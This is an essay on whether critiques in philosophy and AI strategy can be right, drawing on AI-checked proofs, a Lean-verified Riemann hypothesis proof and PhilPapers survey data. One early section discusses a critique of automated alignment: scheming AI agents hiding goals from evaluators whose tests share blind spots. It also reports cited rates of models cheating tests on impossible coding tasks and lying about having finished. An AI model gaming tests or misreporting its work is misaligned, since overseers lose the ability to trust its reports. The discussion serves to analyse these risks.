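# Whether philosophical and strategic questions have answers that a critique could be right about

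## What it means to ask whether a critique is right

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people have free will, what makes an action wrong and how consciousness fits into the physical world, and they still disagree. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly disagree about strategy, such as whether a given plan would keep powerful AI systems safe or whether developers should slow down. Most of the writing in both fields consists of arguments and critiques. A critique, or objection, is a text that tries to refute or weaken a stated position.

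A reader of a critique wants to know whether it is right. In chemistry the meaning of that question is usually clear, because a chemist who objects to a result can usually name an experiment that would confirm the objection. A philosopher who objects to a theory of free will cannot, and some people conclude that there is nothing for the philosopher to be right about. Others think the philosopher's objection can be as right as the chemist's. Three recent objections, to a proof, a forecast and a plan for making AI safe, show most clearly how much such cases differ.

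### A proof, a forecast and a plan

In 1992 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota published a paper on asset bubbles and limits on debt, and the proof of its Proposition 4 contained a mistake. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), researchers uploaded the paper to three AI models and asked each to check that proof. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 at first found the logic sound or essentially sound. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro objected straight away. The trouble lies in a step from "the gaps between successive terms of a sequence shrink to zero" to "the sequence settles at a limit", and ChatGPT gave a sequence for which the step fails:

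$$a_t = \sin(\log(t+1))$$

The gap between successive terms is never larger than the gap between their logarithms, which is less than 1/t and so shrinks to zero. But the logarithm grows without bound, so the sine keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Anyone who has taken a term of calculus can check this, and the check shows that the critique is right. Kocherlakota had published a correction with a co-author in 2023. The proposition still holds, and ChatGPT went on to give a sound proof of it.

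At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how much longer an AI would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and suggested several more years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved a partial result about those zeros. He woke the next morning to the news that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had a proof made with Anthropic's models.

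A forecast of this sort can be checked by waiting. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every inference, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in it was the Riemann hypothesis and nothing weaker, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. So "several more years" was wrong. The event supports Aaronson's reasoning a little less clearly, because he had objected only to being sure. A year without a proof would not have refuted him, and one success may be partly luck. A forecast meant to settle an argument should also have its wording fixed beforehand, and the wording here leaves some room for dispute. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,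 checked in Lean*, relays a magazine report that Alpöge spent months on expert-guided work with the model Claude, so a strict reader could deny that "an AI" proved anything.

A critique of a plan is harder to judge. Several researchers have proposed that each new generation of AI agents do more of the research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Humans would confirm that the early agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Those agents would help gather evidence that the next generation is not scheming either, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that this could end in catastrophe even if no agent sabotages the research.

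Bowkis and colleagues focus their argument on the probability, estimated at the end of each round, that the next agent is not scheming. To estimate it, somebody must judge how far tests on weaker or confined systems apply to a stronger, unconfined one, and combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may have a common cause. Suppose that five tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a scheming agent. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if they fail independently, but once in ten if they share a single blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make mistakes of this kind without noticing, and AI agents to make the problem worse, because training agents to win human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

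The objection that an alignment plan could fail is hard to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. A good outcome would not settle much either, because a plan that could fail may still succeed. Smaller experiments are open to the same objection, since their relevance to the real case is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong. Experts who approved the plan might also have the blind spots that the objection is about.

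Some of the premises can be checked by testing. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that put the rate at which Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks at 45%, and the rate at which GPT-5.5 lies about having finished at 29% of samples. Researchers with access to the models can rerun such tests. But if the figures turned out to be too high, only an illustration would be lost, because the main argument concerns errors that nobody catches.

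### Critiques, conclusions and ground truth

The bottom-line conclusion is the final answer to a disputed question, as opposed to any one argument for or against it. The objection to Kocherlakota's proof is right even though his proposition is true, so a critique can succeed without refuting the conclusion. Mathematicians routinely judge a proof separately from the statement it is meant to prove. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests language models on randomly chosen conjectures, gives proof reviewers one verdict for an invalid proof and another for a false conjecture. A proof is invalid if it contains a false or unjustified step, argues in a circle, omits a necessary case, relies on a condition that does not hold, or establishes a weaker or different statement. To declare the conjecture false, the reviewer needs a counterexample to the conjecture itself. In *Computer-assisted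 Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) found 11 defects in the computer calculations behind a published proof and concluded only that the calculations fail to prove the theorem, which may still be true.

Ground truth is a known right answer that someone can check a judgement against. In mathematics, a counterexample or a machine-checked proof can supply it, and this leads people to concede. In February 2026, OpenAI released its AI model's attempts at ten research problems and thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) records that the company changed its mind after outside commentary.

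Critics also withdraw objections. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection to a condition on the probability of failure, which the manuscript wrote as the symbol for success with a bar over it. Software for extracting text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible mathematics about the altered formula, and could even support a counterexample to it, but it didn't apply to the formula in the manuscript, and the revised audit withdraws it. To be right, a critique therefore needs both good reasoning and an accurate reading of the author's position. In this case, looking at the typeset page was enough to establish that position.

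Philosophers can rarely end a dispute this way. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if, roughly, people have no realistically accessible ground truth for it and no widely accepted method of resolving it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Ethics, free will and consciousness are the standard examples. A question is not conceptual merely because nobody knows the answer. The paper lists the Riemann hypothesis as not conceptual, although nobody knew whether it was true when the paper was written in September 2025. Mathematicians already agreed on what would settle it, and a proof arrived fourteen months later.

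Cooper and colleagues use examples to argue that philosophical questions allow progress through argument. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and Bob answers that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of welfare are infinite. One can judge Bob's answer without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. His point is sensible if Alice left infinite cases open, but nearly irrelevant if she restricted herself to finite ones. A determined sceptic would still dispute that argument brings progress, holding that philosophers only rearrange their disagreements. The sceptic can accept judgements like the one about Bob's answer without granting that many of them ever add up to an answer about utilitarianism.

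A strategic question asks what to do under uncertainty, such as whether a developer should follow the plan that Bowkis and colleagues attack. Such questions usually combine empirical issues, such as how often current agents cheat on coding tasks, with largely conceptual ones, such as whether evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones. The answer also depends on how much risk is worth taking, and people may disagree about that because they care about different things.

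### No answer, an unknowable answer and an answer in dispute

The phrase "realistically accessible" covers several situations that people tend to confuse. A question may have no answer. If Conan Doyle's stories neither state nor imply Sherlock Holmes's blood type, there is nothing for research to find. Other questions have an answer that nobody can know. Some definite number of birds sat on the roofs of Paris at noon on 1 May 1300, but no record or instrument will ever reveal it.

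Some people may also know the answer while others do not. Just before 20 November 2026, Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, as Torres reports, had discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership, while most mathematicians still regarded the problem as open. Alpöge could settle the question for them by publishing the proof. If a philosopher today has the correct theory of free will, publishing it will not settle the question for other philosophers, because they have read the arguments and remain unpersuaded. An outsider cannot tell that philosopher from a colleague who is confidently wrong.

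Lasting disagreement is compatible with all of these possibilities, so it cannot by itself show which one holds. Agreement is not proof of an answer either. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

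How a critique can be right depends on whether the question has an answer and, if so, whether anyone has it or could reach it. If there is no answer, an objection cannot be right by bringing readers closer to it, though it may still expose a contradiction or a false premise. If the answer exists but is out of reach, an objection may bring readers closer without anyone ever being able to confirm that it did. If some people already have the answer, everyone else's resistance to their objections is weak evidence against those objections, but it is hard in practice to tell who those people are.

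Writers on AI safety often take a position, without saying so, on whether philosophical and strategic questions have right answers. Bowkis and colleagues define the hardest research tasks as ones that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". Calling judgement flawed assumes that there is a right judgement. That assumption is fairly safe when the question is whether a particular AI system is scheming, since, borderline cases aside, the system either has a hidden goal or does not. It needs an argument when the question is whether the evidence is good enough to deploy the system.

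### Why it matters for AI critics

This question matters to engineers as well as philosophers because AI models are taking over part of alignment research. They already do it well where a benchmark can check the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. Their best methods could outperform the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. AI critics, the models people use to write or judge critiques, are also quick in mathematics. When a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres. But there is no benchmark or proof checker for the argument that a whole plan is safe. *Introducing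 the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) observes that much of the work of reducing AI risk lacks practical empirical feedback. It measures how well models judge critiques by comparing their ratings with those of human experts, in a dataset named LMCA. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety results should stay provisional until they have survived hostile scrutiny. If AI models are to supply much of that scrutiny, and developers have to decide before any experiment can settle the matter, they need some idea of what it would mean for a model's objection to be right.

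Realists about philosophical and strategic questions hold that these questions have right answers regardless of what anyone thinks or values, so an objection can be right about them as it can about a matter of fact. Others hold that many of the disputes are verbal and arise only because people use a word such as "free" or "safe" differently, in which case the useful critique is the one that exposes the ambiguity. The answers may also depend on values or standpoint, so that an objection that should persuade someone who cares above all about avoiding catastrophe may rightly fail to persuade someone else. LMCA is based on the view that people can establish that a critique succeeds against a particular argument without settling the question the argument was about.

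## How far philosophers disagree and whether they are converging

Each of these views has to fit the same facts about how much philosophers agree. Peter van Inwagen, who works on free will and metaphysics, claimed in 2004 that "there is almost no thesis in philosophy about which philosophers agree." The only exceptions he allowed were negative theses, such as the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. He conceded that physicists at the frontier of their subject disagree as deeply as philosophers do. But physicists also have a large body of theory that they no longer dispute, and van Inwagen thought philosophy had almost nothing comparable.

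### Chalmers's thesis

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) turned this remark into a claim that one could in principle test. He argues that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. The big questions are those that people in the field would themselves list as big, such as how the mind relates to the body or whether there is a god. Convergence on an answer is the rise in agreement on it between the start and the end of a period. Chalmers counts only questions that were big at the start, because people tend to stop calling a question big once they agree about it. He calls convergence large if it is as large as the convergence in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

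Chalmers leaves open how to measure agreement, but suggests starting from a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is how often pairs of respondents disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree by chance. If a question has two answers and chance means a coin toss, D_e is 0.5. When respondents split 80 to 20, two picked at random disagree 32% of the time, and alpha is 0.36. When they split 60 to 40, two picked at random disagree 48% of the time, and alpha is 0.04, which is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce.

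The argument for the thesis has two premises. The first is that philosophers have converged less than scientists on answers, right or wrong, to the big questions of their field. The second is that if so, they have also converged less on the correct answers. The second premise could be false if scientists had mostly converged on errors while the little convergence in philosophy was towards the truth, but Chalmers thinks this is unlikely. A reader who doubts that philosophical questions have correct answers can still accept the first premise, because it is only about agreement.

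One objection is that physics used to be part of philosophy, so philosophy should get credit for the questions that physicists settled. Chalmers replies that one can start counting in 1809 or 1909, after physics had split off. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics left later, but he thinks they settled too few of the big questions to close the gap. Scientists might also have started out closer to agreement and so had less room to converge. Chalmers doubts this, since the big questions of a science are usually in dispute at the time and many end in near-unanimity. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on his judgement of the history, because nobody polled philosophers or chemists in 1809.

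### Hilbert's list and Russell's

The closest thing to historical data on convergence is a comparison of two lists of problems. David Hilbert set out 23 unsolved problems in mathematics in 1900, and Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems by 2014 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and had come close on almost none.

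Mathematicians have since made further progress on Hilbert's list. The Riemann hypothesis is part of his eighth problem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof before mathematicians had absorbed the ideas in it. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published no conventional paper in English. Mathematicians can thus agree that an argument works before most of them understand it, whereas philosophers have no comparable way of checking one.

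The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Hilbert said he had tried to choose definite problems. Where his problems were not definite, mathematicians have done little better than philosophers. His fourth and twenty-third are too vague for anyone to say whether they have been solved. His first problem was the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Mathematicians still disagree about whether this solves the problem. In a 2020 survey, 38% of philosophers said that the hypothesis is definitely true or false, 29% said that it is not, and the rest gave some other answer. So even a precise mathematical question can come to resemble one of Russell's when proof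 from the accepted axioms cannot decide it.

### The PhilPapers surveys

Better evidence about the present comes from two surveys that Chalmers ran with the philosopher David Bourget. In 2009 they put 30 questions to the members of 99 leading departments, and 931 people replied, about 47% of those invited. They also asked philosophers to guess the results. Bourget and Chalmers (2013) report in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* that the guesses were quite inaccurate, which is a reason not to trust anyone's impression of what "most philosophers" think.

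In 2009, only one answer had the support of more than 80% of respondents, which was that there is an external world and people can know about it. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer had less than 60% support.

Bourget and Chalmers summarise the follow-up in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. The list had grown to 100 questions. Everyone received the same 40 and a random ten of the other 60, and could answer more. Respondents could accept an answer or merely lean towards it, endorse several at once, write in their own or say that the question was unclear. The table combines "accept" and "lean towards" responses for six of the best-known questions.

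| Topic | What the question asks | Answers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| External world | Is there a world outside the mind, and can people know about it? | Yes to both (non-sceptical realism) 79.5%; reality is mental (idealism) 6.6%; people cannot know (scepticism) 5.4%; other 9.8% |
| God | Does a god exist? | No 66.9%; yes 18.9%; other 14.0% |
| Free will | Could people be free if earlier causes fixed everything they do? | Yes (compatibilism) 59.2%; no, but people are free (libertarianism) 18.8%; there is no free will 11.2%; other 11.4% |
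| Mind | Is the mind wholly physical? | Yes 51.9%; no 32.1%; other 15.9% |
| Normative ethics | What matters most in judging how to act? | Character (virtue ethics) 37.0%; duties (deontology) 32.1%; outcomes (consequentialism) 30.6%; other 18.2% |
| Newcomb's problem | A reliable predictor has filled a closed box with a large sum only if you will leave behind an open box holding a small one. Do you take both boxes? | Yes 39.0%; no, only the closed one 31.2%; other 30.2% |

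Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. On normative ethics about 15% did so, and others wrote in that they were pluralists. Forcing these people to choose one of three theories would have overstated how much they disagree. But the figures also count people who only lean toward a view together with those who accept it, which overstates how firmly each camp holds its position.

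The response rate was only 23%, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and field of specialisation, few results moved by more than three percentage points, but they could not correct for traits they had no record of. They also acknowledge a strong bias towards English-speaking and analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,430 described themselves as analytic. A sample with more traditions would probably show more disagreement, since even people with similar training split this way.

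Specialists sometimes agree with one another more than other philosophers do, as on Newcomb's problem, where 73% of decision theorists would take both boxes and 21% only one. On the mind, they are about as divided as their colleagues. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary that sorts the answers by field, reports that philosophers of mind at leading departments favor physicalism by 60% to 26%, compared with 59% to 27% among all philosophers at those departments.

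Even when specialists agree, other people may not accept their view. The same commentary, for example, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". Specialists' views are harder to interpret in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists believe in a god, against 17% of other philosophers, setting aside "other" answers. Bourget and Chalmers say their data cannot show whether the specialists have learned something that the rest have not or believers are more likely to take up the subject.

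### Change between 2009 and 2020

To compare the two years, Bourget and Chalmers restricted the 2020 results to 648 respondents from departments like those in the first survey. They measured change by what they call swing:

$$\text{swing} = (p_{2020} - \bar{p}_{2020}) - (p_{2009} - \bar{p}_{2009})$$

Here p is the percentage of respondents who chose only a given answer, and p̄ is the average of p over all the answers offered. Subtracting the average matters because the 2020 format made it easier to endorse several answers, which lowered many of the raw figures.

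On the question about logic, for example, 51.6% chose classical logic, the standard system, in 2009, and 15.4% chose a non-classical one. The average of the two was 33.5%, so non-classical logic was 18.1 points below it. By 2020 the figures were 39.8% and 17.0%, which put non-classical logic 11.4 points below the new average. This swing of 6.7 points was the largest gain for any answer, although non-classical logic's share rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the swing came from people who no longer chose classical logic, or no longer chose it alone, and were now counted under "other".

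The largest swing was 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the standard for saying someone "knows" something is the same in every conversation. The rival view that the standard shifts with context gained 5.1 points. Other swings favoured answers that most philosophers still reject. For example, the view that laws of nature are only patterns in what happens gained 4.3 points.

If philosophers were converging, the leading answers should have gained support. The published comparison covers 29 questions, and the answer that led in 2020 had gained support on 15 of them and lost support on 14, about what one would expect if opinion were drifting at random. Among the six questions in the table, the leading answer gained on all but normative ethics, but only by 0.5 to 3.5 points. With samples of this size, chance differences in who replied could produce a swing of two or three points.

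Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part both times. Most swings in this group were under 2%, which they take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a swing is a net figure. If 20 people gave up physicalism and another 20 took it up, the swing would be zero. The small swings do show that the group's overall views changed very little after eleven more years of reading and argument.

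The largest swing in this group, 5.9 points, was on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. More of the group now said not to divert it. But answers also depend on the order of the questions. In 2020, excluding "other" answers, 89.2% of respondents favoured diverting the tram if they saw this question before a similar case in which one must push a man off a footbridge, and 77.5% did if they saw it after. That gap is wider than any swing in eleven years. Such order effects seem to be rare, since Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found none.

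Eleven years may be too short to show convergence. Chalmers suggests that, on an optimistic view, 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. Spread evenly, that is about one percentage point or less every eleven years, which surveys of this size could not detect. The results are therefore strong evidence against rapid convergence but hardly any evidence against slow convergence. PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles* lists no survey after 2020, so there are no later figures to compare.

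### What philosophers agree on

The respondents were fairly optimistic about their subject, with 42% saying that philosophy makes a lot of progress, 47% a little and only 4% none. A majority, 56%, said that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge. They are hardly neutral judges, but their answers are compatible with the disagreement in the table, since an individual philosopher may know the answer to a question on which the profession is too divided to have collective knowledge. Chalmers adds that much of what philosophers know collectively concerns smaller matters than the big questions, and that they agree most readily on claims that rule out a view or connect one view with another.

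The usual example is Edmund Gettier's objection to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Her belief is true and justified, but most people would deny that she knows the time. David Lewis supplied a more formal example by disproving the natural assumption that the probability of "if it is cloudy, it will rain" is just the probability of rain given cloud. He proved that no reading of "if" makes the two match in every case, unless the probabilities are trivially simple.

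Even on such claims, philosophers agree less than they tend to suppose. When Bourget and Chalmers asked about the analysis of knowledge in 2020, 24% of respondents chose justified true belief, the theory Gettier is famous for refuting. Some of these respondents may accept his cases but think a stricter notion of justification deals with them. Still, 63% explicitly rejected the theory, which is fewer than rejected the existence of God.

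Some evidence suggests that philosophers also agree on conditional claims. Respondents who thought a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine rebuilds the body from new matter, also tended to think a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy (the correlation was 0.65). Philosophers who disagree about survival thus seem largely to agree that the two cases have the same answer, although a general attitude to technology might produce the same pattern.

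Philosophers also agree more about some particular actions than about theories of what makes actions right or wrong. In 2020, 82% held that abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances and 75% held that capital punishment is impermissible, while no ethical theory had even 40% support. This agreement may not be the result of argument. Chalmers notes that when philosophers converge on a moral question, such as whether all people are equal, they may only be following the society around them.

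Small results in philosophy could in time add up to answers to the big questions, as they often do in science, but only if researchers build on findings they have not checked themselves. The philosopher Lewis Ross writes in the abstract of *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (LSE, 2026) that philosophers now divide the big questions into ever smaller ones, much as scientists do, but are notoriously reluctant to defer to one another's published work.

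## The view that the questions have answers

Realists hold that the questions have right answers whatever anyone thinks or values. They can accept all the disagreement that the surveys found, since people can disagree for centuries about a matter of fact. On their view, a critique is right if it attacks a false premise or a faulty inference. The faulty step in Kocherlakota's proof was already invalid when he published it in 1992, so a reader who objected to it then would have been right even if every economist had disagreed. Realists think that an objection to a theory of free will can be right in the same way.

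The case for realism is strongest for questions that plainly concern how things are. In 2020, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 65% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some fish are conscious, and 15% rejected or leaned against it. Borderline cases aside, either some fish feel something or none do, and philosophers could not change which is true by voting or by caring about different things. Whether a god exists seems to be a matter of fact in the same sense. Rejecting realism about every philosophical question is also awkward, because "no philosophical question has a right answer" is itself an answer to a philosophical question. Realists do not have to hold that every philosophical question has a right answer. Chalmers, for example, has some sympathy with the view that there are no objective truths in ethics, but finds the same view implausible for philosophy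 as a whole.

Realists disagree about how well people can find the answers. Hopeful realists think philosophers have found many and will find more, while sceptical realists think people are badly placed to know the answers.

### Problems that philosophers may have solved

Hopeful realists usually begin with the historical record. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers endorses Timothy Williamson's remark that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924. But Chalmers thinks little of this knowledge answers the big questions. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar defends a bolder view he calls reasonable optimism, arguing that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their big problems, so we should expect them to solve reasonably many more.

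Stoljar argues that many philosophical problems are what he calls boundary problems, which consist of three claims that cannot all be true. One claim sets a limit on what can be true or on what people can reasonably believe, and the other two together imply that something lies beyond that limit. His main examples are René Descartes's problem about mind and body and David Hume's problem about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

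| | Descartes on mind and body | Hume on induction |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Every truth is about extension in space or depends on truths about extension | Reasonable beliefs about matters of fact are either perceptions or follow from perceptions by logic |
| What would lie beyond it | Truths about thought | Beliefs about the future |
| Why there is a conflict | There are truths about thought | Some beliefs about the future are reasonable |

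Descartes held that matter is nothing more than extension in space. He thought he understood extension fully, and so could see that thought was something else and needed an immaterial mind. Later scientists and philosophers came to think that matter fills space, and that nobody fully understands what fills it. Thought may therefore depend on matter even if it does not depend on extension, so Descartes's reason for believing in an immaterial mind is gone. Hume's argument that induction is irrational likewise assumed that a reasonable inference must guarantee its conclusion. Nearly all philosophers now reject that assumption, because evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

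Stoljar gives two more recent examples in a post on OUPblog. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine asked how words can have meaning if only behaviour could determine what they mean and behaviour does not determine it. Philosophers have since dropped the assumption that only behaviour could determine meaning. At about the same time, philosophers of history asked how one historical event can cause another if causes need strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others answered by loosening the connection between causes and laws.

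One objection is that philosophers still argue about mind and body. Stoljar replies that they share a topic with Descartes but ask a different question about it. If a historian shows that the First World War caused the Second, people will probably ask what caused the First, but nobody concludes that the historian made no progress. This is a good reply to the claim that philosophy never makes progress. It is less convincing as evidence that philosophers have solved the big problems, because whether a problem counts as solved depends on how narrowly it is stated. If a problem includes an assumption that people later reject, rejecting it will always count as a solution. Hume also argued that any appeal to probability assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what is in doubt, and philosophers who no longer demand conclusive inferences still have to answer this argument.

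Another objection is that rejecting an assumption is only negative progress. Stoljar points out that when three claims conflict, the only way to resolve the conflict is to give one up. On his account, a critic who shows that the supposed limit is false has already solved the problem. He grants that philosophers also want positive explanations, and thinks they have improved these too. For example, most philosophers of mind now accept that many conscious states consist in being aware of properties.

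Bryan Frances and Herman Cappelen are also optimists, and argue that philosophers disagree less than people suppose. Surveys record which conclusions people accept, so they can miss agreement about particular arguments. In 1982, for example, Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical fact and still not know what it is like to see red, and concluded that some facts are not physical. Some early critics accused him of a simple fallacy, like inferring that Superman and Clark Kent are different men because Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can. Philosophers of mind now agree that Jackson did not commit this fallacy, though they remain divided over whether the mind is wholly physical.

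### Premises that opponents can reject

Even if the questions have answers and philosophers have had good arguments for some of them, those arguments persuade few people. Chalmers attributes this to premise deniability. Mathematicians and scientists start from axioms and observations that hardly anyone in their field will deny. He calls a premise a consensus premise if the community regards it as undeniable, or thinks that denying it has enormous drawbacks. A decisive argument uses only consensus premises and inferences that are equally hard to deny. Unlike scientists, philosophers have very few decisive arguments for strong conclusions.

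Philosophers can use axioms and observations too, but these almost never imply a philosophical conclusion by themselves. One has to add a premise that connects them with the philosophical question, and an opponent can usually reject that premise at little cost. The theory of relativity, for example, bears on presentism, the view that only the present exists. An argument from one to the other might run:

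1. No experiment can establish which distant events are happening now, because observers in relative motion get different results and none of them has a better claim to be right.
2. If no experiment can establish a single present for the whole universe, there is no such present.
3. If only the present exists, there must be such a present.
4. So presentism is false.

The first premise comes from physics, and few presentists would dispute the third. A presentist can reject the second by saying that there is a universal present which physicists cannot detect. This requires believing in something that physics does not need, but that is a much smaller drawback than denying a well-replicated observation. Chalmers treats relativity's bearing on presentism as one of the rare cases in which science has come close to settling a philosophical question, yet presentism still has many serious adherents.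 In 2020, 27% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the A-theory of time, the family of views to which presentism belongs.

If the premises together imply that presentism is false, an opponent who is sure that presentism is true can also infer that one of the premises is false. Philosophers do this all the time, and their colleagues do not treat it as an admission of defeat. Philosophers who respond this way then develop a version of their view that avoids the argument, so bad versions disappear but the view survives in a more sophisticated form. Chalmers says that philosophical arguments typically lead "not to agreement but to sophisticated disagreement."

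A realist will insist that whether a premise is true doesn't depend on whether people can comfortably reject it. If the second premise is true, the argument refutes presentism and the critics who use it have been right all along, whereas the presentists are right to hold out if the premise is false. A true conclusion can therefore go unaccepted indefinitely even when everyone is reasonable by the profession's standards. But anyone whose argument has failed to persuade can give this explanation, including people with bad arguments, so a philosopher cannot use it as evidence of being right.

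Several independent arguments can support a conclusion much more strongly than one. If three arguments each rest on one doubtful premise, and each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three premises are false is less than 1%. In practice, arguments for the same conclusion often share a weakness, such as reliance on the same kind of intuition, and an opponent who has rejected one can easily reject the others. Chalmers thinks that accumulated arguments rarely settle anything in philosophy. A possible exception is the case against sense-datum theories, which hold that people directly perceive mental objects rather than the things around them. Only 5% of respondents still favoured such a theory in 2020.

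### Gettier's counterexample

The best-known critique to have won wide agreement is Gettier's 1963 argument against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he seems to be right only by luck.

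This argument also has premises that someone could reject. Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones, and that justification carries over to whatever a person correctly deduces from a justified belief. The reader also has to agree that Smith does not know. But rejecting these premises has more serious consequences than rejecting those of the argument about presentism. Someone who says that Smith was never justified, because good reasons must guarantee the truth, will also have to say that most beliefs about next week's weather or the result of a job application are unjustified.

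Gettier's task was also easier because he was attacking a claim about every possible case of knowledge, which a single exception could refute. That helps to explain why philosophers agree most readily on negative claims. They did not go on to agree about what knowledge is. In 2020, 32% of respondents favoured a different analysis of knowledge, 31% thought that no analysis is possible, and about a quarter kept the theory that Gettier had attacked. In general, David Lewis wrote, "The theory survives its refutation—at a price." He thought that Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel might be the only people to have refuted a philosophical theory conclusively.

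For a realist, Gettier's critique is right whether or not anyone accepts it, and agreement with it is only evidence that it is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable people's judgements about imaginary cases are. Williamson argues that these are ordinary judgements about what would be so in some situation, which people make successfully every day. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, replies that people can often settle everyday disagreements of this kind by pointing to a fact. If I say that you would have missed the bus without your alarm clock, you can tell me that you were already awake. There is usually no such fact to point to when philosophers disagree about an imaginary case. Williamson's defence therefore works best for judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as the one about Smith and the coins, and helps little with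 the rest.

Sceptics can also accept that Gettier was right but deny that this helps much. Brennan, in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, observes that refuting a theory brings people closer to the truth only if the number of possible theories is limited. Otherwise, philosophers can refute thousands and be no nearer the right one. Philosophers also tend to revive refuted theories in improved forms.

### Disagreement between equals

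The main argument for the sceptical form of realism starts from disagreement between epistemic peers. Two people are peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally careful, intelligent and free of bias. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Most people would say both should become much less confident, since neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake.

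Christensen and Adam Elga generalise this into conciliationism, the view that people should usually move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with them. Elga holds that people should give a peer's view the same weight as their own. In the simplest version, someone who is 90% confident of a claim and meets a peer who is 10% confident should end up at 50%. A philosopher who accepts conciliationism and treats the other side in a long-running dispute as peers should therefore have little confidence in her own answer, or in any objection that the other side has considered and rejected.

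Thomas Kelly replies that people often need not change their minds when a peer disagrees, because the peer may have misjudged the evidence. If one person has assessed the evidence correctly, it still supports their conclusion after someone else misreads it. But the person who misread it will also claim to have assessed it correctly. Kelly's reply explains how one side can be justified in standing firm, but does not help either side find out which one is. A realist who thinks that critiques can be right without anyone accepting them should welcome this distinction between being justified and being able to tell that one is.

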